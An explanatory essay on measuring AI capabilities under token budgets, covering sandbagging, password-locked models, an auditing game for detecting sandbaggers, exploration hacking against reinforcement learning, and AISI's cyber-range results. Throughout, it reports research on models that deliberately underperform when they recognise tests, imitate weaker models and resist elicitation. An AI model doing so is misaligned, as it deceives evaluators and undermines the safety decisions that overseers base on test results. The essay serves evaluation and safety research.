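Sandbagging produces a floor that finer scoring and more runs cannot remove. If a model deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test, 300 failures put its success rate below 1% only in situations it takes for tests. They are not evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined whether auditors could find such models. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, split into two teams. The first prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, two of which would underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no hidden ability but did have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

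In the first phase, the auditors had 160 hours of work and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three innocent models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because they had learned to imitate the outputs of a weaker model. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better than transcripts but also reacted to the distracting habits. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

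In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Yet the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, because demonstrations sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. A jump in score after one demonstration could be due to sandbagging, an unfamiliar format or ordinary under-elicitation.

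The restored score may be enough for a safety decision, because a developer who wants to know what a model can do needs its best performance, whatever caused the earlier low score. The cause matters more when the developer is deciding whether to trust the model's behaviour on other tests.

The choice of training examples was crucial. Training a model on demonstrations of tasks it was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on the tasks it was sandbagging. This fits the password experiments, where training on unlocked subjects helped little. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how this could go wrong. A developer collects ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random, and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, in which case training would not have corrected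 the sandbagging.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, sets out two further conditions. Training must penalize the model for underperforming, and the penalty must remove the underperformance. The first condition fails if the model could do better than the people demonstrating the task, because copying them already gets the best possible training score. AI agents may also work best in ways that people would not. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents asked for their score about eight times as often as human participants did, so imitating a human could make them worse. Redwood is more worried about such mundane failures than about models deliberately interfering with their own training.

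However, a model can deliberately interfere with fine-tuning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively and found that the models could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, while still doing well on related tasks.

In the constructed data set, the model succeeded in 16 of 20 runs with 100M tokens, so it was not hiding the ability altogether. It could still have been sandbagging in short runs. The evaluator could test this by fine-tuning the model on a few successful transcripts from similar tasks and then repeating the 20 runs at 1M tokens. Suppose five succeed, where none did before. If the training had made no difference, all five successes would fall in the second set of runs only about one time in 40. The result would suggest that someone able to fine-tune the model does not need 3M tokens, but it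 would not establish sandbagging, since the model might have learned a shorter route from the transcripts.

### Are artificially hidden abilities like natural ones?

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why password-locked models may be too easy to unlock. The lock can be a simple rule, whereas a natural ability might stay hidden for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The researchers first trained most of their models to be good at the hidden task, which probably kept the skill easy to recover. The models' weak answers were also imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point, whereas an ordinary model might never produce the right behaviour by chance.

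They also tested a related worry, that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, which further fine-tuning easily reverses. They trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, with the lock in place from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked after training, but it worked. This is somewhat reassuring, though the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was a toy.

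Taylor and colleagues similarly caution against generalising from their own success with single demonstrations. A model that sandbagged because of goals it had developed, or because it had reasoned its way to sandbagging, might adapt to elicitation attempts. It might also be easier to catch, since its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. The circuit-broken models show that the method of hiding a capability matters a great deal even among artificial cases, so the quick recovery of password-locked models is better treated as a favourable case than a typical one.

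Experiments on ordinary models have the opposite problem. The models that improved after training 13 parameters or studying 29 worked solutions had not been trained to hide an ability, so the results are more natural, but nobody can directly check how much of the ability the models already had. The multiplication experiment comes closest to avoiding both problems, because the researchers knew the model had the skill, having taught it themselves, and had not trained the model to conceal it. A similar experiment with a harmless part of a dangerous task, such as reading network logs, would show how quickly a realistic skill comes back when the model has not been trained to hide it.

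## Tests that tell a capability from a measurement limit

Researchers can check whether a password-locked model has the capability, but an evaluator with an ordinary model and a curve like the constructed one has to run more tests to find out what the zeros mean. The eight tests below start with the one that takes the least effort, and a bad result early on can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the successes came from a leaked solution file, there is no need to estimate the curve's midpoint precisely.

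### Planning the tests

Under AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments, researchers should establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They should also keep test material out of whatever they use to improve the model, fix egregious failures, and report both positive and negative results. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of AI evaluation bodies, also includes elicitation experiments in evaluation design.

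For the constructed data, the baseline would be the original prompt, tools and scorer, rerun alongside each change. Otherwise, a better result could be due to a repaired server or an updated model. Choosing the analysis beforehand means deciding whether the main result is completed runs or completed steps. An evaluator who looks at both can usually find one that supports a favourite explanation. A pilot of three or four runs would catch a broken tool before it spoiled 100 runs.

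The table gives the result that each reading of the sudden rise predicts. "Small budgets" are those below the onset.

| Test | Effort requirement | Measurement floor | Supplied ability | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit the successes | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine, but key steps came from added help | Leaks, shortcuts or scoring errors |
| 2. Run a reference solution and an able model | Both pass, given enough effort | Both pass, unless the set-up is faulty | Both pass | Both pass, and a wrong solution may too |
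| 3. Classify the failed runs | Most ran out of budget while advancing | Many came close, refused or hit a fault | Most got stuck where help was later added | Most got stuck without finding the shortcut |
| 4. Rescore with milestones | Progress at small budgets | Progress at small budgets | Progress stops where help is needed | Full marks with steps missing |
| 5. Add runs below the onset | Few or no successes | Some successes, if runs were too few | No successes without help | Any successes use the shortcut |
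| 6. Try easier and harder variants | Shorter variants need less effort | Simpler variants succeed at small budgets | Success depends on whether the help fits | Success has little to do with difficulty |
| 7. Spend the effort differently | One long run beats many short ones | Short runs do as well, if runs were too few | Help matters more than tokens | Whatever exposes the shortcut helps |
| 8. Use fresh variants without hints | Little change | Little change | Successes fall | Successes fall |

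Tests 1 and 8 are the best at detecting supplied ability and false successes, but they barely help separate an effort requirement from a measurement floor. Separating those two takes a combination of tests 3 to 7. The milestone row has the same entry for both readings because a run that needs 10M tokens to finish should be partway through at 1M, whether or not partial progress counts toward the score.

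### Checking the successes and the set-up

The constructed data set has only 40 successes, so someone can read every transcript. The one success at 3M tokens is the most important to read closely, because the onset and the upper limit on the slope both depend on it.

METR's guidelines describe signs that a model has memorised a task. The model may quote an existing solution word for word, score highly while showing little understanding, or write a working program straight out where a person would have to build and debug it. A better result than on other tasks isn't enough by itself to show memorisation. METR also worries that a developer could lower its model's score by declaring inconvenient successes spurious, so METR recommends altering and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug or if a new human trial shows the task has become easier.

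Reading every transcript is impractical in larger evaluations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has used AI tools to search transcripts for cheating and has fixed cases the tools found in its own evaluations.

A reference solution is a set of actions known to complete the task. The evaluator should run it through the same interface the agent uses, because running it from an engineer's computer would not reveal a firewall that blocks only the agent. Submitting a deliberately wrong solution is also useful, because if both pass, the scorer is at fault.

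This doesn't test the agent software, so the evaluator also needs a model known to be able to do the task. The same model can do much better in one program than in another. In 2024 experiments, METR ran agents on 195 tasks it hadn't used to develop them. GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time in METR's basic program. It did noticeably worse in two open-source agent programs, based on LangChain and AutoGPT. An evaluator who had used only one of the open-source programs could have blamed the model for failures the software caused.

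The METR experiments also compared versions of GPT-4. The pre-trained version succeeded 5% of the time in the basic program, and OpenAI's further training raised that to 30%. METR's own work on prompts, tools and choosing among several possible actions added only eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant. METR concluded that a model should have basic training in following instructions and acting as an agent before an evaluation, and tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to get after that training. But METR had only limited access to the model and spent only a day or two improving prompts for the pre-trained version.

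Evaluators can use a password-locked model to test their elicitation methods. METR suggests putting one through the whole evaluation and checking that the lock doesn't lower its final score. If the lock lowers the score, the same methods would also have missed at least some hidden abilities in an ordinary model.

### What stopped the failed runs

A success rate doesn't show why attempts failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals, tool faults and failures characteristic of particular models. These all score zero but call for different responses.

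METR sorts failures by whether modest elicitation could fix them. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, such as repairing a program that cuts off the instructions or training the model a little so it stops refusing. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or can't use what it learned earlier in the run. METR calls the remaining failures "tradeoffs" because they are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could lead to more mistakes elsewhere.

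Running out of tokens can fall into any of METR's categories of failure. It is a bug if someone set the wrong limit and a tradeoff if the agent was too careful. When the agent misjudges how many tokens its plans will use, METR treats the failure as real if its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the estimates are consistently off in one direction, the failure is more likely to be spurious, because one reminder in the prompt might correct it. METR expects spurious behavioural failures to recur in the same form and to be recognisable to an attentive person with no expertise in the task.

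Suppose the evaluator in the constructed example reads the 20 failed transcripts at 1M tokens and finds the following.

| What stopped the run | Runs | METR's category |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the limit while still completing steps, with much careful checking | 12 | Tradeoff |
| Misunderstood a technical point and never recovered | 3 | Real |
| Refused, or left the rest of the work to a person | 4 | Spurious |
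| The command line crashed | 1 | Spurious |

METR would leave the three real failures alone. For the five spurious ones, it allows an evaluator to fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. Counting all five as successes would raise the success rate at 1M from 0% to 25%. That figure is cautious for a safety decision but a poor estimate of ability, because all five may fail again for other reasons. Rerunning them would give a better estimate.

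A developer who read only the score of zero would miss evidence of both an effort requirement and a measurement floor. The 12 runs that reached the token limit are the best evidence in this record of an effort requirement, and they would be stronger evidence if some of them finished when the evaluator resumed them with more tokens. The refusals point to a measurement floor, since someone might get past them without a larger budget.

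METR tells evaluators to work on failures using a separate set of development tasks before running the test tasks, which makes it harder to tune the agent to the test itself. If new causes of failure keep appearing, evaluators may stop after dealing with the five most important ones. An evaluator with only one constructed task would have to develop fixes on similar tasks.

In 2024, METR presented these categories as informed guesses and had not confirmed that they are natural groupings. Transcripts are also limited as evidence, because the auditors who fine-tuned suspected sandbaggers found that a sandbagging model can make mistakes that look like honest ones.

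### Twelve steps or two

Suppose the constructed task has 32 steps, and runs at 1M tokens complete 12 of them on average. It would then be hard to argue that the model has no relevant ability at that budget. The lack of full completions would also be less surprising. If every step had the same reliability and a run ended at its first failure, an average of 12 steps would imply a reliability of about 93% per step and a completion rate of about 10%. The chance of seeing no completions in 20 runs would then be about 13%.

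If the average is two steps instead, the same calculation gives a reliability of 67% and a completion rate of about one in 400,000. The zero then looks like a fair measure of what the model can do with 1M tokens.

Either conclusion could still be wrong. The first 12 steps may be so easy that much weaker models also complete them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. The task could also need more serial work than 1M tokens allow, so that no run at that budget would finish, however well it started.

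An average of two completed steps could come from a second step that uses most of the budget, even though the later steps are quick. It could also come from refusals, or from a scorer that accepts only one way of doing the third step. In these cases, changing the budget, the prompt or the scorer might raise the average a lot.

The results at larger budgets give some idea of which account is plausible. A run that kept completing 12 steps per million tokens would finish all 32 in about 2.7M, but only one run in 20 succeeded at 3M. The later steps must be harder or take more tokens, or many runs must stop making progress. At two steps per million tokens, a run would need 16M to finish, yet eight runs in 20 finished within 10M. Those runs must have sped up after a slow start, which fits a single early step that takes many tokens better than a general lack of skill.

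Averages also hide differences between runs. If twelve runs complete 20 steps and eight complete none, the average is 12. That pattern suggests that something stopped the eight runs at the start, and removing it might raise the average to 20. If every run instead stops after exactly 12 steps, the likely cause is the thirteenth step. METR treats very large differences between runs on one task as a warning sign, because they can result from ambiguous instructions, crashes or lucky guesses.

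Without any new runs, the evaluator can check the logs of the 10M-token runs to see how many steps the eight successful ones had completed when they passed 1M tokens. If they had completed about 12, the short runs were probably on track to succeed when the limit stopped them. If they had completed 20 and the failed runs only seven, the outcome was usually settled by then, and many of the short runs would have failed with any budget. This comparison again assumes that long and short runs start the same way.

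If the agent completes two steps on average, a better experiment would start it at the third step with a fresh 1M tokens. Rapid progress from there would suggest a single obstacle near the beginning. A completed run would not count as a success on the original task, though, because the evaluator supplied the first two steps. The milestone estimators described earlier have the same limitation.

### More runs, new variants and different ways to spend tokens

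Additional runs at 1M tokens are most informative if one succeeds. As the curve fits showed, further failures would be consistent with both a hard threshold and a very low success rate.

An evaluator should try both variants with fewer steps and variants with simpler steps. Suppose the model succeeds on a 16-step version at 1M tokens but still fails on a 32-step version with much simpler steps. That is evidence for an effort requirement, because shortening the task helped and simplifying its steps didn't. If the model succeeds on the simpler 32-step version, 1M tokens is enough for that many steps, and the original was probably too difficult for the test to detect the model's skill.

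METR expects the success rate to fall in a reversed S-curve, from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. If a model fails fairly easy variants, that suggests a problem with the elicitation. If it succeeds on very hard ones, that may mean a lucky guess can pass.

The next test compares ten separate runs of 1M tokens with one run of 10M. In the constructed data, all 20 short runs failed, whereas eight of the 20 long runs succeeded. These results don't establish that one long run is more likely to succeed than ten short ones. If short runs had a 5% success rate, a group of ten would have the same 40% chance of at least one success as a single long run, and all 20 short runs would fail about 36% of the time. It would take about 60 straight failures to make a 5% success rate implausible.

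Results on this test vary greatly across real tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench (a set of medical conversations), about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and between 23M and 30M on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On the software tasks, each of the ten runs therefore needed 2M to 3M tokens before splitting the budget was worthwhile. An effort requirement would produce this pattern, but the test doesn't show how much of the requirement comes from the task and how much from the agent's way of working.

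The evaluator could also let each short run save its files and notes for the next. If ten linked runs of 1M tokens do as well as one run of 10M, the model needs 10M tokens in total but not in one session, so a limit on tokens per session would offer little protection.

Telling an agent whether each answer is right can reveal another kind of wasted effort. On TerminalBench, models given this feedback got 90% of their gain from resubmission within five submissions, while models without it needed up to 14. If the same feedback moves the constructed curve to the left, the agent was using some of the 10M tokens to work out whether it had succeeded.

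The right range of budgets also changes from one model to the next. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but AISI and Irregular found that models released around November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical cyber evaluations. The older models often lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over long periods. An evaluator who keeps a budget chosen for an older model might mistake the budget cut-off for a limit on the new model's ability.

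For the last test, the evaluator changes details that shouldn't matter, such as names, passwords and file locations, and removes any hints. Before running the model, the evaluator should check that a person finds the new version equally hard. If the success rate at 30M tokens falls from 75% to 10%, the original successes probably came from memorised answers or hints. Comparing runs with and without hints at both 1M and 30M tokens would then show how much of the rise came from the hints. If success stays at 75%, the rise probably isn't due to memorised answers or hints, but it could still involve a shortcut that all the variants share.

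### "The Last Ones"

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, is a real example of a task with no completions at small budgets. AISI records both completed runs and completed steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions in April 2026. In May, AISI added results for a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

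| Model | Runs | Completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 0 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | not given |

These runs had limits of up to 100M tokens. Sonnet 4.5 also had 15 runs limited to 10M.

The step counts show a more gradual rise than the completions do. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the task, but counting only completions makes the ability seem to appear suddenly with Mythos Preview. Even the difference in completions between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview could be luck. If both had the same chance of completing the task, all three completions would fall in Mythos Preview's ten runs about one time in ten. The newer version's six completions, against none by Opus 4.6, are much harder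 to attribute to chance.

The increase in the average from 16 steps to 22 came mostly from runs that finished every step. Three such runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that the first version of Mythos Preview completed. Its other seven runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. There may be a difficult stage in the middle, after which the rest is easier, or a few runs may have made better early choices. The step counts for individual runs would help to decide between these explanations.

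AISI saw no completions with budgets below 30M tokens. The evidence favours an effort requirement as the explanation, because runs complete more steps as they use more tokens but finish the task only at large budgets. The evidence also suggests a measurement floor in the completion score, which is correctly zero below 30M tokens but doesn't reflect the steps those runs completed.

Ten runs without a completion by 30M tokens don't establish that 30M is a fixed minimum, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% at that budget. The number of tokens needed may also depend heavily on the agent software. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, the token budget includes everything the model reads and writes, and an agent rereads its record each time it acts. If the record is 100,000 tokens long, 30M tokens allow only 300 actions. Software that kept a shorter record might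 complete the same task with far fewer tokens and no change to the model.

McFadyen and colleagues found that two of the five models they examined on this task, Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off by 100M tokens. Each model had five runs, so one more step in one run would have raised its average by 0.6 percentage points. A gain of that size between 50M and 100M tokens would have meant a growth rate of about 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens, twice their cut-off for a plateau. So neither model can have gained a single step in any of its five runs after 50M tokens.

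McFadyen and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 appears to have hit a "capability floor", meaning a limit of the model rather than the test. The plateau partly supports this, because the last 50M tokens brought no further progress and the score gives credit for individual steps, which rules out all-or-nothing scoring as the explanation. But the obstacle could still be a refusal, a tool that Sonnet 4.5 uses badly or the way the software summarises old work. Reading the transcripts and starting a run beyond the point where it stalled would test those possibilities. Until that is done, we know only that Sonnet 4.5 got no further with more tokens in this set-up.

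The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average that was still short of completion. Any completions in its five runs must have come between 30M and 50M tokens, which would be a very steep rise. A little more time would not have turned its remaining failures into completions. AISI found that the first version, however, was still improving at 100M tokens.

The help AISI gave the agents probably doesn't explain the rise, because they had it at every budget. AISI directed them explicitly and gave them access to the network from the start, which made the task easier than a complete attack. False successes are harder to rule out. Two companies' models completed the task, and the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, so a single freak result is an unlikely explanation. But several models could find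 the same unintended shortcut, and in its posts AISI doesn't describe an audit of the 12 completions or say what stopped the failed runs.

AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

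Both networks lack active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. The completions therefore show what these models could do against a small, weakly defended network. A defended version might stop the same attack early, or force the agent to use tokens to avoid detection. AISI planned to add active defences to its tests. In the meantime, it could publish the token count at which each existing run completed each step. That would show whether the successful runs were ahead from the start or moved ahead at one stage.

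## From the curve to a safety decision

A developer usually has to decide whether a model needs safeguards before it can finish every useful test. It bases the decision on a curve, some failed runs and a judgment about who might misuse the model. The same curve can support different decisions for different attackers, because the risk depends on the success rate at the level of effort each attacker could put in.

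### What successes and failures can prove

One valid success shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failures don't show that it can't, however many there are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how probable a result would be from a model with an ability and from one without it. If the evaluator's procedure reports a false success 5% of the time, a success can be up to 20 times as probable from a model that has the ability as from one that lacks it. If a model with the ability succeeds only very rarely, a string of failures is almost equally probable from both.

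Failures can be stronger evidence than successes when estimating how often a model does something. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1% and 0.5%, over 520 independent prompts. Getting no harmful answers is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate. Getting exactly one is still about seven times as probable at the lower rate, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five.

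In the constructed data, all 20 runs at 1M tokens failed. A model that never succeeds is about 87 times as likely to produce that result as one that succeeds one time in five. But the result is very weak evidence against a success rate of one in 400. A developer who wants to rule out an ability therefore has to specify a success rate, a level of effort and a number of attempts.

### Two attackers and one curve

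Suppose the developer requires safeguards if an attacker has at least a 50% chance of completing the constructed task across all the attempts they could make. One attacker can use only 1M tokens per run. Another has 100M tokens and can divide them among runs in any way.

The next table gives the first attacker's chance of at least one success under four assumptions, all compatible with the 20 failures. It treats the runs as independent.

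| Assumption about runs of 1M tokens | 1 run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold at 2M tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Serial-work curve | 0.04% | 4% | 30% |
| Pharmacologists' curve | 0.25% | 22% | 92% |
| 95% upper bound from the 20 failures | 13.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If this attacker gets only one attempt, even the upper bound is well below 50%, and the developer can reasonably decide against safeguards. With five attempts, the bound rises to 53%, so the developer can no longer rule out the risk from these data alone. More testing could help, since about 430 straight failures would lower the bound for 100 attempts to 50%. Those runs would use at most 430M tokens, around 15% of what the original experiment could have used.

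For the second attacker, the data already justify safeguards. A single run of 100M tokens succeeded 80% of the time, and the one-sided 95% lower limit on that rate is about 60%. Splitting the tokens into ten runs of 10M would probably work better. At the observed success rate of 40% per run, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%. If the true rate is 22%, the lower limit from eight successes in 20 runs, the chance is still 91%.

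Splitting helps only if the attacker can recognise a success and if a failed attempt doesn't alert the target. But even an attacker with only one attempt is above the 50% line, so further runs at 100M would be unlikely to change the decision.

### What attackers can afford

To use a curve this way, a developer has to place real attackers on the effort axis. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts them into five financial tiers, based mainly on what terrorists and cybercriminals have spent. The last column of the table below shows how many 100M-token runs an attacker in each tier could buy at $20 per run, twice the average cost of AISI's runs with a 50M-token limit.

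| Tier | Budget | Example | Runs of 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP, 2010 | Up to 50 |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted train bombing in Germany, 2006 | 50 to 2,500 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1M | September 11 attacks | 2,500 to 50,000 |
| High | $1M to $10M | Conti ransomware campaigns | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Substantial | Over $10M | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme | Over 500,000 |

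Nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots in one study of Western Europe fell in the two lowest tiers. But even an attacker in the lowest tier could pay for dozens of long runs, so one is unlikely to stop at 1M tokens for lack of money. More plausible reasons are a limit the developer sets on each account, or a lack of skill or patience. The account limit protects only as long as the attacker can't open more accounts or carry notes from one session to the next.

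Money is one of six attributes in Zhang's scheme, along with technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure and time. For a biological weapon, tokens may be the cheapest thing an attacker needs, and an evaluator would learn more from a curve plotted against hours of laboratory work.

Developers' published frameworks are rarely this specific. In the versions that Zhang collected up to April 2026, Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" when discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Magic, a smaller developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1M for computing. An evaluator could turn Magic's description into a test budget, but would have to guess with the other two. Zhang points out that such descriptions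 don't specify whether an evaluator should report the chance of success in five attempts or in 100.

### How much elicitation is enough

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a feature that developers' policies share. Full elicitation here means that developers intend not to underestimate what a model can do, but they differ on how much effort that takes.

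Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind want elicitation effort to be comparable to a motivated attacker's. They see no clear stopping point, because there will always be some way to improve the score. They consider it "likely too conservative" and a poor use of effort to exceed any likely attacker's effort, after adjusting for the quality of the work, and they leave the right amount as an open question. As a reason not to stop early, they cite a study in which techniques including tools and step-by-step reasoning improved results on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times.

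Their objection to using more effort than an attacker would is stronger for expert hours than for tokens. Expert hours are scarce, and a developer that uses thousands of them to imitate a government has fewer left for building safeguards. Extra tokens are much cheaper. Testing beyond an attacker's budget also doesn't have to exaggerate the danger, as long as the evaluator plots the whole curve and reads off the result at the attacker's level of effort. The results at higher effort show what a richer attacker could do, or what the same attacker could do after prices fall.

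In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Its evaluators use the most capable settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Elicitation should also match the attacker's access, so evaluators should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, since techniques keep improving. The framework's description of this approach sets no minimum number of tokens, runs or expert hours. Microsoft's framework, which Zhang quotes, comes closer to an explicit calculation by requiring evaluators to extrapolate from their own resources to the attackers' resources.

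An attacker may have a resource that an evaluator can't make up for with extra effort. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of a serious cyberattack, gives the example of a government with a private database of software vulnerabilities. An evaluator without that database could use far more tokens than the government and still not discover what the model would do with the database. The model's failures in testing would then be good evidence about what ordinary criminals could do with it, but weak evidence about what that government could do.

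Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could get a model to do by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. The main question is whether the test team has more labour and skill than the attackers it represents. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than all the lone terrorists who might try. It doesn't have more than everyone who works on open models, but it can repeat its tests using the methods they publish.

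Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that something in a real conversation might unlock dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing, even if nobody is trying to bring it out. The clearest case is a model that sandbags. To cover this risk, the evaluator has to test a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might, which can't be achieved by adding tokens alone.

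### Measuring how well elicitation works

With Kaur's method, an evaluator can judge a testing procedure by how well it works instead of how much effort it took. The evaluator tries it on models known to have the ability, such as password-locked ones, and on models known to lack it. Suppose testers using the procedure find the ability in nine out of ten models that have it and wrongly report it in one out of ten that don't. They are then nine times as likely to find nothing in a model that lacks the ability (90%) as in one that has it (10%).

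The campaign counts as one trial, even if the testers send 100 prompts, because they choose each prompt based on earlier answers. To get a second trial, another team has to start from scratch. Even several failed campaigns will be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, while the comparison models did not.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose it considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Before release, it then needs results that are at least 100 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Two failed campaigns of the kind just described give a factor of 81 and three give 729, so the developer needs three failed campaigns.

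### Inconclusive results

Some evaluations end without a clear answer. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a policy threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers the model's scores along with the other evidence. It can recommend treating the threshold as crossed or not crossed, or ask for more investigation, such as tests by outside experts.

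OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, describes a more cautious practice. OpenAI allows for a safety margin and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule it out.

This practice gives developers a reason to test more, because they must add safeguards whenever they can't rule out an ability. Reporting the highest budget with no observed success rewards small tests instead. But the incentive to test more depends on what counts as ruling out an ability, and OpenAI gives no confidence level or number of attempts in that passage.

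OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before concluding in September 2026 that it did. Precautions also require resources. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin.

Similarly, Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that getting a clear answer about its next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its existing methods.

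Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach to safety margins, which is to act before the model reaches a policy threshold. The developer chooses a lower score that should indicate the model is still some months, or some amount of training compute, away from the threshold. This leaves time to prepare safeguards. A sudden rise in the curve makes such a score hard to choose. On the constructed task, the model would not have reached a warning score of 20% with a budget of 3M tokens, although it succeeded 40% of the time with 10M. A warning based on completed steps might have come earlier.

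Even a precise curve can't settle a safety decision if the developer hasn't said how much risk it accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. With such wording, two people could agree that an attacker has a 30% chance of success and still disagree about whether the framework requires safeguards. The study assessed written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

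### When prices fall

A decision based on what attackers can afford goes out of date as prices fall. Suppose reaching the onset on some harder task costs $3,000. If the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, it will fall to *C* after ln(3,000/*C*) / ln *f* years.

| Yearly fall in price | Time to reach $1,000 | Time to reach $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Fivefold | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
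| Tenfold | 0.5 years | 1 year |

The attack would become affordable at the top of Zhang's lowest tier once its cost fell to $1,000. If the cost falls tenfold each year, that would take about six months, so a yearly evaluation could miss it.

The relevant price is the cost of completing the task, which is the price per token times the number of tokens the model needs. If a new model needs a quarter as many tokens but each token costs twice as much, the task costs half as much as before. If each token instead costs half as much, the task costs an eighth as much as before. A general trend in token prices can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of a particular attack.

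It also matters whether the saving comes from cheaper computing or a better model. Cheaper computing leaves the original curve over tokens unchanged but lets each attacker buy more tokens. In the constructed example, an attacker who can afford only 1M tokens today could afford 10M in a year if prices fell tenfold. The success rate per run would rise from about 0.25%, on the fitted curve, to 40%. A better model has its own curve, which evaluators have to measure separately.

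A developer can allow for falling computing prices by testing at higher token budgets now. If it wants a decision to hold for two years and expects prices to fall fivefold each year, it should test at 25 times the tokens an attacker can afford today. If it expects a tenfold fall each year, it should test at 100 times. This matters most for models with openly released weights, because the developer can't withdraw them or add an account limit later. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation and tighten access, as Redwood suggests doing when elicitation methods improve.

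### "Any model will succeed with enough help"

The amount and kind of help an evaluator adds matter, because an attack that takes $20 of tokens is open to far more people than one that takes a year of work by a team of specialists. Shah and colleagues partly agree with the sceptical view that elicitation proves nothing because any score will rise with enough help. But extra effort doesn't always work. Sonnet 4.5, for example, made no progress on The Last Ones after 50M tokens.

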